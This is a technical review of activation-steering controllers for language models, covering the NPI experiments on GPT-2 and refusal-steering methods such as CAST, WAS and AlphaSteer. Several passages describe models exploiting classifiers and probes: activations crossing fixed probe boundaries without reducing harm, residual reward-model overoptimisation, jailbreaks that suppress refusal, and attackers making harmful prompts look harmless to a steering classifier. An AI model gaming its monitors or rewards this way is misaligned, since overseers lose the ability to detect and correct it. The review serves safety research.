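Suppose a window had just two activation values, s₁ and s₂. In ordinary runs both are 1 when GPT-2 is about to write "cat" and 0 otherwise, but only s₁ influences the choice of word. The classifier has no way to discover this from the data, so it might learn to use both equally:

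Y = σ(4s₁ + 4s₂ − 4), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This gives 0.98 for (1, 1) and 0.02 for (0, 0). If the NPI adds (0, 2) to a window at (0, 0), Y rises from 0.02 to 0.98, but GPT-2 writes the same text as before. With the usual weights, the content term falls by about 40. The discriminator may well detect the change, since (0, 2) never occurs in ordinary text. But even if the discriminator's output rises from 0.02 to 0.98, the fluency term grows by only 12 and the stability term by 2. The NPI's total loss therefore falls by about 26, even though it hasn't made GPT-2 mention a cat.

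Brown and colleagues countered this in some experiments by continuing to train the classifier alongside the NPI. The program applied the word rule to the text of each edited run to get a new label L′, and the classifier minimised BCE(Y(S′), L′). In the example, the window at (0, 2) contains no "cat" and gets the label 0, so the classifier learns to rely less on s₂. Once s₂ no longer affects the classifier's output, the NPI can reduce the content term only by raising s₁, which does change the text.

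There is little evidence that continuing to update the classifier helped the NPI. Only one of the 11 listed NPIs, the one that avoided "cat", had a classifier that kept learning, and Brown and colleagues published no comparison with and without the updates. Related work gives better reasons to expect a benefit.

The same failure had already occurred in game-playing agents. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes agents that learn from a reward predictor, a network trained on comparisons between short clips of behaviour. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless identical rallies. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agents' behaviour changed.

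*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) made the comparison on language models, training a LoRA adapter instead of a separate network. The experimenters fitted probes, small classifiers of activations, to recognise harmful answers. They then trained two models, which readily complied with harmful requests, so that the probes would stop detecting harm. With fixed probes, the activations moved across the probes' decision boundaries and the probe loss fell to zero, but the average harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the experimenters updated the probes after each training step, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability stayed close to its original level.

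Even then, the models didn't learn to decline harmful requests, and at most 1% of their answers were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained how to cook a "bomb" chicken dish, and many other answers were broken text. Updating the classifier can prevent one way of exploiting it, but it still rewards any output that lacks the property it detects. The NPI's fluency and stability terms are meant to narrow the range of outputs that are rewarded.

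The two methods also updated their classifiers differently. The NPI method trained its classifier on text that the controlled model had just produced, so the labels could directly reveal a new way of cheating. The other method retrained its probes on the same labelled texts each time, using activations from the latest version of the model.

Repeated updates have limits, though. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest outputs, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. A much larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of human judges. The language model exploited its reward model less in later rounds, but a small amount of exploitation remained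 after the fourth round in every variant.

The best results by far came from training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far. The update rule for the NPI's classifier, as written, uses only the edited windows and drops the original ones. This could be a problem for avoidance because, as the NPI improves, nearly every new label is 0. A classifier that always outputs 0 would fit those labels well but give the NPI no further guidance. Brown and colleagues noticed that their classifiers tended to exploit the imbalance in heavily skewed data sets.

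### How large an NPI is

The NPI's size follows from its input. Each activation vector in GPT-2 small holds 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library. The experiments limited GPT-2's context to 10 tokens, so two layers over 10 passes give

2 × 10 × 10 × 768 = 153,600 numbers.

The appendix of Brown and colleagues gives the input size as 153,500, apparently a slip. The NPI's first matrix reduces this input to 50 numbers, and its last expands 50 numbers back to full size. Using the printed figure, these two matrices hold 2 × 153,500 × 50 = 15.35 million weights. The seven matrices between them add only 9,375, for a total of about 15.4 million. The constants added at each layer bring this to the reported figure of about 15.5 million, roughly 12% of the size of GPT-2 small.

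For GPT-2 medium, vectors of 1,024 numbers and a window of 15 tokens give an input of 460,800 numbers. With outer matrices 112 units wide, the NPI had 103.7 million weights, roughly 29% of the frozen model's 355 million (the figure given on Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium* page).

The NPI for GPT-2 small is only 25 units wide at its narrowest point, so it must compute all 153,500 corrections from 25 numbers. The final step is linear, D_out = Wa + b, where a is a list of 50 numbers. In activation steering terms, b is a fixed steering vector for the whole window, and the columns of W are 50 more steering vectors whose strengths depend on the input. The narrow layer may be useful when data are scarce. Seven of the 11 listed NPIs trained on 693 windows, far too few to determine 15 million independent weights.

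The design scales badly with text length because its input covers w positions in each of w passes, and so grows with the square of w. With a window and context of 100 tokens, an NPI of the same width for GPT-2 small would need about 1.5 billion weights, 12 times as many as GPT-2 small itself. The translation actor of 2017 took one state at a time as input, so its size did not depend on sentence length.

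## What the Neural Programming Interface experiments showed

Brown and colleagues tested the NPI mostly on single words. Each NPI had to make GPT-2 use a word or avoid it, and they scored it by the share of outputs that contained the word. The main comparison covered three tasks, each with 500 short inputs and greedy decoding. Crowd workers rated the fluency of the outputs from one to five stars.

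The experiments compared the NPI with the version of PPLM that follows a classifier's gradient and with a simple probability rule that acts only on GPT-2's output. The rule induces a word by picking it whenever its probability is above zero, and avoids a word by setting its probability to zero.

| Task and measure | NPI | PPLM | Probability rule | Unmodified GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induce "cat" (random Wikipedia inputs): outputs with the word | 48.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0% |
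| Fluency | 3.39 | 3.63 | 4.14 | 3.45 |
| Avoid "cat" (inputs containing it): outputs with the word | 11.2% | 10.0% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| Fluency | 3.61 | 2.81 | 4.01 | 3.60 |
| Avoid offensive terms (inputs containing them): outputs with a term | 17.6% | 17.0% | 16.6% | 28.4% |
| Fluency | 2.94 | 2.39 | 3.45 | 2.91 |

### Inducing a word

The NPI did best at inducing "cat", which appeared in 244 of its 500 outputs and in 116 of PPLM's. In a separate test on 1,000 inputs, the word appeared in 47.6% of the NPI's outputs and in 0.2% of those from a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 50,209 sentences containing "cat".

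These baselines were weaker than they look. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the rule, taken literally, would have produced "cat" at every step. It never did, presumably because greedy decoding had already set the probability of every token except the most likely one to zero. In that case, the rule could produce "cat" only where GPT-2 would have produced it anyway. Adding a constant to the logit for "cat" would have been a stronger baseline.

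The fine-tuned copy had learned to imitate sentences about cats, which doesn't teach a model to bring up cats after an unrelated opening. Fine-tuning with a more suitable objective works much better. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) re-tested 12 systems under shared conditions. One of them, a language model fine-tuned to include given keywords, included every keyword in nearly all its outputs.

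PPLM may also have been at a disadvantage. Its word-list version seems the natural choice when the target is one word, but Brown and colleagues did not report testing it.

When success is measured by counting words, some odd outputs also count as successes. One NPI continued a text about a programming interface with the Linux command "cat", and another ended a passage on the Korean War with a "cat-and-mouse game".

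An NPI trained on only 691 examples produced "cat" in 33.3% of outputs, although certain words and phrases kept recurring, a sign of overfitting. Brown and colleagues suggest that NPIs could therefore suit settings with few labelled examples. This is open to doubt, because the classifier used in training may need many more labelled examples than the NPI. The appendix doesn't list the settings for this run, but for seven other NPIs trained on 693 windows, the classifiers needed between 6,006 and 70,455 labelled windows.

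### What an embedding shift measures

A count of "cat" misses outputs that move towards the topic without using the word. To detect these, Brown and colleagues used GloVe embeddings, a published table that assigns each word a vector of 300 numbers so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. They represented an output by the average of its word vectors,

e(T) = (1/n) Σ_i g(w_i),

where g(w_i) is the vector for the i-th of n words. An embedding shift occurs when the average for the controlled output lies closer to the vector for "cat" than the average for GPT-2's original output does.

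On the 1,000 inputs, 94.8% of the NPI's outputs shifted towards "cat", compared with 64.5% for the fine-tuned model and about 50% expected from random changes. The word itself appeared in 47.6% of the NPI's outputs. Even if all of those shifted, at least 90% of the outputs without the word did too. Brown and colleagues found words such as "furry" and "purred" in these outputs, along with other animals such as dogs and squirrels, so the NPI had evidently learned more than a single word. Earlier in training, the same NPI wrote "cat" more often, in 54.2% of outputs, but shifted only 79.8% of all outputs.

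The size of the shifts is harder to interpret, because averaging over all the words hides changes of topic. Replacing one word in 20 moves the average vector by only a twentieth of the distance between the two words' vectors. Brown and colleagues took the small average shift, 0.125, as a sign that the text had stayed close to its original topic, but in one of their own samples a passage about a writer's first book turns into remarks about a cat.

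For avoidance, it is unclear whether a high figure means success or failure. By the printed definition, it means that the text moved towards the forbidden word, but these shifts are labelled "successful" in one table.

### Avoiding words

The NPI had no advantage at avoidance, the task closest to a safety filter. The word "cat" appeared in 56 of 500 outputs with the NPI and 50 with PPLM, a difference well within chance. It appeared in three with the probability rule.

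The counts for offensive terms were 88 for the NPI, 85 for PPLM and 83 for the rule, compared with 142 for unmodified GPT-2. All three methods helped, but their counts are too close to rank them. The NPI and PPLM may also have run on different sizes of GPT-2, because the appendix lists this NPI as a controller for GPT-2 medium, while PPLM ran on the small version. It is unclear why the rule left so many terms in place, but GPT-2 may split many of them into several tokens, which a rule can't ban one by one without also blocking harmless words.

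The larger reductions come from a second set of tests, which compared the NPI only with unmodified GPT-2.

| What the NPI had to avoid | Unmodified GPT-2 | With the NPI | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A racial slur (2 terms) | 52.1% | 0.5% | 140 |
| A gender slur (4 terms) | 90.2% | 10.3% | 1,000 |
| A controversial politician's name | 76.2% | 54.2% | 500 |
| Offensive speech (116 terms) | 88.4% | 58.0% | 500 |

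The racial-slur result is impressive, but a probability rule is well suited to banning two terms, and nobody reported how the rule scored on this task. The 0.5% figure can't be exact, since one output out of 140 is 0.7%. On the broad list of 116 terms, the NPI removed only about a third of the offending outputs.

The published tables also differ slightly in other places. The figures for "cat" are 47.6% and 48.8% for induction, and 11.0% and 11.2% for avoidance, probably because one table covers 1,000 inputs and the other 500. The politician's name appears in 52.4% of outputs in one table and 54.2% in another. One of these figures is probably a misprint, because the other figures for that test are identical in both tables.

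The difference between induction and avoidance makes sense given how the methods work. To make "cat" appear in a text about a war, a controller has to change the preceding words until "cat" fits, which it can do by editing the hidden activations. Keeping a word out only requires blocking it when GPT-2 would choose it. The rule does this exactly, whereas the NPI has to compute its corrections for the whole window in advance.

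Brown and colleagues argue that a ban would still fail in harder cases, such as a word that offends only in some contexts, or "I doubt your sanity", which insults without any offensive word. The objection is fair, but they didn't test the NPI on such cases. Its classifier learned from labels assigned by a word list, so its training didn't directly teach it to treat that sentence as offensive.

### How fluent the controlled text was

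In all three tasks of the main comparison, the NPI's average fluency was within 0.06 stars of unmodified GPT-2's. PPLM scored a little higher than the NPI when inducing "cat" and much lower in both avoidance tasks, where its text more often broke down. The two methods removed about the same number of words in the avoidance tasks, so on these ratings the NPI's advantage there was its fluency.

However, the ratings are too noisy to support fine distinctions. In the "cat" induction task, the probability rule produced no embedding shift, which suggests that its outputs were the same as GPT-2's, yet raters gave them 4.14 stars and GPT-2's 3.45. Brown and colleagues noticed a similar gap in a test with politicians' names. They attributed it to variability among raters, who had scored the rule's outputs several weeks after the others and at a different time of day. The rule's high scores are therefore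 weak evidence that it produces better text.

GPT-2 was also an easy baseline to match. The small model saw only 10 to 15 tokens of context and always took the most likely next token, which often produces repetitive text even without a controller. The NPI could make the repetition worse. In one published sample, the NPI for avoiding offensive language made GPT-2 repeat "I'm not a dog" until the end of the output. This counts as successful avoidance because the sentence contains no listed term.

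### Names and word length

Three NPIs were meant to make GPT-2 output the names of candidates from recent US presidential elections. GPT-2 produced none of these names by itself on the test inputs. The NPIs succeeded in 46.7% of outputs for candidate A, 34.0% for candidate C and 1.0% for candidate B. For B, 49.8% of outputs shifted towards the name, about what random changes would give.

Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to how prominent each candidate was in the news when OpenAI trained GPT-2. This fits the method, which relies on behaviour that GPT-2 already shows. But too little training is another possible cause. According to the appendix, the NPI for B was trained for 30 passes through its data, and the other two for 70. Without a longer run for B, we can't tell whether the failure came from a gap in GPT-2's knowledge or from the shorter training.

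Of the tests with published scores, only the word-length test targeted a general property of the text instead of a list of words. One NPI learned to make GPT-2 use short words and another to make it use long ones, each from 1,899 windows. Over 1,000 samples, the average word length fell from 3.82 letters to 2.90 with the first NPI and rose to 4.10 with the second. The number of words longer than 5.26 letters fell from 9.4 per output to 3.4 with the first and rose to 14.0 with the second. Fluency changed little, from 3.79 stars to 3.75 with the first and 3.65 with the second.

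Brown and colleagues say that an NPI, unlike a restricted vocabulary, still allows a long word when no short one will do. This is plausible, but they published no comparison with a rule that simply lowers the probability of long words.

### The reviewers' objections and the authors' warning

All four NeurIPS reviewers of Brown and colleagues' paper commented on repetitive or clumsy samples. One called the word tasks "quite narrow" and asked for the obvious baselines, which were banning words outright for avoidance and raising their probability for induction. The same reviewer wanted an experiment that changed only GPT-2's output layer, to test whether editing inside the model was necessary. Others asked for a comparison with PPLM, more human evaluation and tests on other language models. Two of the four judged that the work could not be reproduced from the description they had.

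The published version addressed some of the reviewers' concerns. It includes the PPLM comparison, the probability rule and human fluency ratings, and the authors released their code. It has no output-layer experiment and tests no language model other than GPT-2. Every scored task except word length is still scored by counting words from a list, and the training description is still hard to follow. The meta-review had also asked for a clear statement of the limits.

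Brown and colleagues wrote that NPIs "are not fail-safe regulatory tools" and should never serve as a final quality check. They warned that an NPI can change the activations so aggressively that the output becomes incoherent, or so little that the unwanted content remains. They recommended using NPIs to look for faults and biases in a model, or to prepare responses in advance for further checks. The avoidance results support this caution. In the test with 116 offensive terms, 58% of all outputs still contained at least one of them with the NPI in place.

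### Little follow-up

No other group seems to have published a replication of these results. Brown and colleagues' code repository includes four trained NPIs and default settings that should reproduce the gender-slur experiment. An extended copy of the repository lists sentiment control and control of several targets at once as unfinished tasks, and apparently no results for either have been published.

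Later researchers paid more attention to PPLM than to the NPI. Lorandi and Belz re-tested 12 systems, including PPLM but not the NPI. The omission is little evidence about the NPI's quality, because they searched an archive of computational linguistics papers and added two systems from outside it that other papers often used as baselines. Most of the systems did worse than their developers had reported, which is a reason for caution about any claim that has not been re-tested. In 2023, Turner and colleagues credited papers from 2022 and 2023 with pioneering the control of language models through their activations.

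David Wingate, who co-wrote the NPI paper, later worked on a different method. *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction in Language Models* (Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen, 2022) treated PPLM as the method to match and did not cite the NPI. It also tested whether GPT-2 could be steered to use the word "cat", as the NPI experiments had. None of GPT-2's 100 completions of "I thought the movie was" contained the word. When about 20 sentences about cats were placed before the opening, 60 did. With a learned prompt of 32 vectors, trained to imitate the effect of those sentences, 69 did. The test used a single opening and far more context than the NPI experiments allowed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the NPI's 48.8%. They suggest that a much simpler controller, with no access to the middle layers, could compete with the NPI on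 its best task.

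## Controllers that decide when and how strongly to steer

A steering vector is far smaller than an NPI, but an NPI computes its corrections from the input. A fixed vector at a fixed strength shifts the model's activations in the same direction by the same amount for every prompt. This is a serious defect for safety, because a developer who wants a model to refuse more requests for help with a crime also wants it to keep answering questions about cooking. Several controllers from 2024 to 2026 therefore keep a fixed vector but use the model's activations to determine when, or how strongly, to add it.

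### The refusal direction

The vector is usually the refusal direction, along which a model's activations move when it declines a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) extracted it from several chat models as a difference of means. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use a similar method, comparing 32 prompts that a model should refuse with 32 it should answer and reading the residual stream at one position near the end of each prompt. Adding the resulting vector, r, makes a model refuse harmless instructions, and removing the component of h along r makes it comply with harmful ones.

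According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues later identified cones of directions, each of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They read the first from activations at the position of the user's instruction and the second from activations just after it. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A controller that reads activations may therefore detect an attack that the model fails to refuse.

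A better choice of direction doesn't seem to make steering selective. Joad and colleagues computed 11 refusal directions for different kinds of request, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions were distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering Google's Gemma 2 9B made it refuse 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. The steering strengths used were close to saturation, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals.

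### Why the best strength varies

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which the steered vector goes straight to the output matrix. Adding αv then changes each logit by an amount proportional to α. If the model has learned its training data perfectly and v is a difference of means, the steered probability of a token z after a context c is

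p_α(z given c) ∝ p(z given c) · e^(αM(z)),

where M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the positive examples used to build v, minus its average in the negative ones. Differentiating gives

d log p_α(z) / dα = M(z) − (average of M under the steered probabilities).

That average increases with α as probability moves to tokens with a high M. Most tokens therefore become more likely at first, peak when the average reaches their M, and then become less likely. Only the tokens with the highest M keep becoming more likely.

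Suppose the vocabulary is "Sure", "Sorry" and "cannot", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2. For a prompt where the initial probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, "Sorry" peaks at α ≈ 1.39. For a prompt where they are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it peaks at α ≈ 0.46. If a developer uses 1.39 for the second prompt as well, "cannot" gets about 65% of the probability, and at larger values of α the model would produce almost nothing else.

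The theory predicts a "sweet spot" in steering strength, where the intended words are more likely but the output hasn't yet collapsed onto a few tokens. Its position depends on the context, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adapting the strength to the prompt. Their very simple model treats each concept as a separate set of words and allows only one concept per context, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, but they confirmed its qualitative predictions on eleven language models.

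### A switch that turns steering on

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add an on-off switch. Besides the refusal vector v, their method, CAST, has a condition vector c that represents a category of prompts:

h′ = h + f(h) · αv, where f(h) = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Here proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, so the test measures how much of h's length lies along c. The program also applies tanh, a smooth squashing function, to the projection. Once the condition is met, the program adds the refusal vector in every later forward pass.

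To find the condition vector c for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca collection. The vector is the direction in which the activations of the combined set vary most. A search then tries different layers and thresholds, with steering triggered either above or below the threshold, and keeps the combination that best separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones. For the 8-billion-weight model Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and steering whenever the similarity fell below 0.048. CAST is a borderline case of a learned controller because it uses no gradient descent, but its search fits the threshold to labelled examples.

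With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of 450 unseen harmful prompts, up from 19.3%. Its refusals of 500 unseen harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on the harmless ones.

A developer can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse one so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversal worked better when the allowed category was unlike the others, so restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

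The low refusal rate on harmless prompts is only limited reassurance, because those prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless examples used to fit the condition. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested CAST on mathematics, and all three of their models scored zero. They attribute this to the rule misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts. However, in *Guiding Giants*, Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025) found that CAST only reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 77.6% to 75.4%. The zero scores therefore probably depend on how the experimenters fitted the condition.

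### A network that sets the strength

Hegazy and colleagues replace the switch with a small trained network. Their method, Weighted Activation Steering (WAS), uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network, with 1,024 hidden units. The MLP reads the activations at the last token of the prompt from the top third of the frozen model's layers. It outputs an overall strength s and, for each layer l, a weight w_l between 0 and 1. During the answer, the program adds this vector at every layer:

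Δh_l = α · s · w_l · d,

where α is a constant, set to 2, and d is a fixed vector of length 1. Since the MLP reads the prompt and the program edits later tokens, WAS doesn't need the NPI's second run. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so the top third gives 40,960 inputs. With one hidden layer, the MLP has about 42 million weights, roughly 0.5% of the frozen model's size.

Hegazy and colleagues computed the direction d from the model's output matrix, not from activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They averaged the matrix rows for phrases such as "I'm sorry", subtracted the average for phrases such as "Sure", and scaled the result to length 1. Adding d near the top of the model therefore raises the scores of refusal words almost directly.

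Suppose that α = 2 and w = 0.5 at some layer. For a harmful prompt with s = 0.9, the program adds a vector of length 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. For a harmless prompt with s = 0.05, the length is only 0.05. In the earlier two-token model, with d = (0, 1) and a starting probability of 0.12 for "refuse", the harmful-prompt edit raises that probability to 0.45 and the harmless-prompt edit raises it to 0.13. WAS repeats the edit at all 32 layers, so the total push can be much larger.

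Training is cheap because it uses only stored activations. The MLP learns to output s = 1 for harmful prompts and s = 0 for harmless ones by minimising

L = λ · mean over harmful prompts of (s − 1)² + (1 − λ) · mean over harmless prompts of s².

No gradient passes through the language model. The MLP is in effect a harm classifier whose output sets the steering strength, and the loss does not measure whether the model then refuses.

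| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | CAST | WAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, toxic user prompts (ToxicChat) | 32.0% | 46.0% | 93.0% |
| Refusals, jailbreak prompts | 12.2% | 63.9% | 78.9% |
| Refusals, direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 91.5% | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| Score on maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.6% | 75.4% | 77.1% |
| Score on general knowledge (MMLU) | 63.0% | 61.9% | 60.8% |

On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the steered model won 49.8% of comparisons with the unsteered one, so ordinary answers apparently suffered little. But s is small rather than zero for harmless prompts, so raising the steering strength α also steers those answers more. Doubling α to 4 raised ToxicChat refusals only from 93.0% to 95.1%, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 42.1%.

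The refusal figures may be somewhat inflated, because the main check searched the answers for the same phrases that define d, including "I don't" and "designed to", which also occur in answers that comply. GPT-4o served as a second judge. The benign tests lack harmless prompts that sound dangerous, where a harm classifier is most likely to make mistakes. Hegazy and colleagues point out that an attacker could write a harmful prompt whose activations look harmless to the MLP, which would make s nearly zero and switch off the protection.

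### Whether the layer weights can learn

The loss contains s but not the layer weights. Let a be the MLP's hidden layer, so that s is one linear function of a, and w = σ(Va + b), where V and b belong to the layer-weight output. Because w doesn't appear in L,

∂L/∂V = 0 and ∂L/∂b = 0.

With the published loss, V and b therefore receive no gradient and stay at their random starting values, apart from any weight decay. Hegazy and colleagues argue that the layer weights are learned indirectly, because both outputs share the hidden layer. Training does change a, so w can differ between kinds of harmful prompt, as they observed. But a random readout of a trained hidden layer would also produce such patterns, and nothing in training favours the layers where steering works best.

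The average layer weight was 0.509, close to the 0.5 that σ gives for an input of zero. But when the researchers set every weight to exactly 0.5, refusals fell from 93.0% to 71.8% on ToxicChat and from 78.9% to 58.6% on jailbreak prompts. They conclude that the learned weights are essential.

This result is hard to reconcile with the loss. The average weights differ by less than 2%, but the drop on ToxicChat is about as large as the one from reducing α from 2 to 1.1. The random weights may have emphasised useful layers by chance, or the code may differ from the published equation. Steering only the top ten layers gave 81.2% refusals on ToxicChat, compared with 52.4% for the bottom eleven, so the distribution over layers matters. To show that training improved this distribution, the experimenters would have to compare the trained weights with random ones of similar spread, over several training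 runs. Their published ablation compares the trained weights only with uniform ones.

### AlphaSteer and the null space

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, replaces the MLP with a matrix Δ at each steered layer:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ is the steering strength. The aim is to make Δh zero for benign prompts and equal to the refusal vector r for malicious ones.

The first condition is a constraint. Let H_b be a matrix whose columns are activations from benign prompts. Then ΔH_b = 0 means that every row of Δ is perpendicular to every benign activation. The set of vectors x with xᵀH_b = 0 is called the (left) null space of H_b. Sheng and colleagues find it as follows:

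1. They compute H_bH_bᵀ, which is only as large as the activation vector is long, however many prompts there are. It has the same null space as H_b, because xᵀH_bH_bᵀx is the squared length of H_bᵀx, and that is zero only when H_bᵀx = 0.
2. They find its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix only stretches. An eigenvalue of zero means that no benign activation has any component in that direction.
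3. They collect those eigenvectors in a matrix U and form P = UUᵀ, which removes from any activation everything outside the null space.
4. They write Δ = AP, where A is free to learn. Whatever A is, ΔH_b = APH_b = 0.

With many benign prompts, the activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues, a chosen percentage of the total, as zero. As a result, the edit on benign prompts is close to zero but not exactly zero.

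The second condition determines A. A should make APH_m as close as possible to R, where the columns of H_m are activations from malicious prompts and every column of R is a copy of r. A penalty on the size of AP limits overfitting. This is a regularised least-squares problem with an exact solution, so AlphaSteer needs no gradient descent.

The solution is simpler than the description of a matrix that constructs a steering vector for each activation suggests. Since all columns of R are the same, the learned matrix always has the form Δ = ruᵀ for some vector u, and so

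Δh = (u · h) r.

Every prompt is steered along the same refusal vector, and only the strength varies. AlphaSteer has nearly the same target strengths as WAS, 1 for malicious prompts and 0 for benign ones, but computes the strength with a linear function of the activation.

For example, suppose the benign activations are (2, 0) and (5, 0), a malicious one is (1, 2), and r = (−1, 1). The null space contains only multiples of (0, 1). Without the penalty, u = (0, 0.5). The strength u · h is then 0 for both benign prompts and 1 for the malicious one. A new benign prompt at (3, 1) gets a strength of 0.5, because no benign example had a component along (0, 1). The constraint therefore protects only prompts that resemble the benign examples.

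Sheng and colleagues applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful questions. They measured utility by averaging scores on AlpacaEval, two maths tests and XSTest, a set of safe questions meant to reveal excessive refusal.

| Model | Attacks refused: unsteered | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered | Fixed vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
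| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 100% | 97.3% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

The fixed vector is the same r that AlphaSteer uses, so this comparison isolates the effect of varying the strength. The fixed vector stopped slightly more attacks, but with it Llama answered only 4.0% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 91.2% with AlphaSteer and 92.4% without steering. Surgical instead refines the direction by removing components linked to false refusals, then applies the vector to every prompt. This helped less than varying the strength. Surgical stopped 82.8% of attacks on Llama, but the model answered only 62.0% of the safe questions.

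AlphaSteer's weakest result was against prompts in cipher, of which Llama refused 63%. Its performance on larger models and on reasoning models is unknown.

### A gate for every token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start by measuring how a written instruction changes a model's activations. They generate an answer with a steering prompt, such as an instruction to be sycophantic, then run the model on that answer with and without the prompt. The answer's tokens are identical in both runs, so subtracting the activations gives the prompt's effect at each token. In Llama 3.2 3B, the effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others, which a constant steering vector can't reproduce.

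Their controllers, called prompt steering replacement (PSR) models, add a gate to the vector:

h′ = h + α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z.

Each steered layer needs only two trained vectors, the direction z and the gate's weights w, and one trained number, b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a token for which w · h + b is −0.3 gets no edit, and one for which it is 1.2 gets 1.2αz.

Training minimises the mean squared difference between the activations with the gated vector and those with the written prompt. A PSR model can steer one layer or all of them. The single-layer version must match the prompt's activations at that layer and every later one, so the gradient must pass back through the frozen layers above it. WAS and AlphaSteer avoid this backpropagation. Training also adds a penalty when the gate is almost always closed, because a ReLU that outputs zero everywhere passes back no gradient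 and can't recover.

Heyman and Vandeputte can also discard answers in which the prompt failed to produce the trait or made the text incoherent, so the controller may be more reliable than the prompt it imitates. They report better results than existing steering methods, especially when they require coherent text. However, the gate relies on the assumption that a prompt acts along one direction per layer, which they acknowledge doesn't hold for every instruction.

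All four methods edit along a fixed direction, at least within a layer, and only its coefficient depends on the input.

| Method | What multiplies the direction | When it changes | How it is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | α or 0 | When the condition is met | Search for a layer and threshold that separate labelled prompts |
| WAS | α · s · w_l | Once per prompt | Gradient descent on labelled prompts |
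| AlphaSteer | λ(u · h) | With the activation | Exact least-squares solution on labelled prompts |
| PSR | α · ReLU(w · h + b) | At every token | Gradient descent towards a prompt's effect on activations |

### PID Steering and the meaning of "closed loop"

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard engineering tool, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, to activation steering. A PID controller repeatedly measures an error, which in a car's cruise control is the difference between the desired and actual speed. The proportional term responds to the current error, but on its own it can leave a lasting error, for example on a long hill. The integral term adds up past errors and removes the lasting error, but it can overshoot. The derivative term dampens the overshoot by responding to how fast the error is changing.

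PID Steering replaces time with the layer number k. The error r(k) is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of training prompts at layer k, such as non-toxic and toxic ones, and the steering vector for that layer is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)].

With K_i = K_d = 0, this is an ordinary difference-of-means vector at each layer. In a one-dimensional example with K_p = 1, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05, if the errors at the first three layers are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the vector at the third layer is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.665. The integral term adds 0.18 because earlier errors persisted, and the derivative term subtracts 0.015 because the error is shrinking.

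Nguyen and colleagues call PID Steering a closed-loop design, but the feedback runs across layers, not from the text produced. In the sequential version, they steer the training prompts at one layer, measure the error that remains at the next, and use it to compute the next vector. This feedback occurs only while they build the vectors, and it uses averages over the training set. In the non-sequential version, they measure all the errors without steering, so there is no feedback. When a user types a prompt, the program adds the finished vectors without measuring anything. PID Steering therefore sets how strongly to steer at each layer, but not when to steer.

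Two other methods that Nguyen and colleagues discuss come closer to using feedback from the text, because they respond to activations, which depend on the text so far. LiSeCo checks the activations at each decoding step and moves them into a region treated as safe. RE-Control uses a trained network to estimate how good the final answer will be, and adjusts the hidden state by gradient steps during generation, much as PPLM does.

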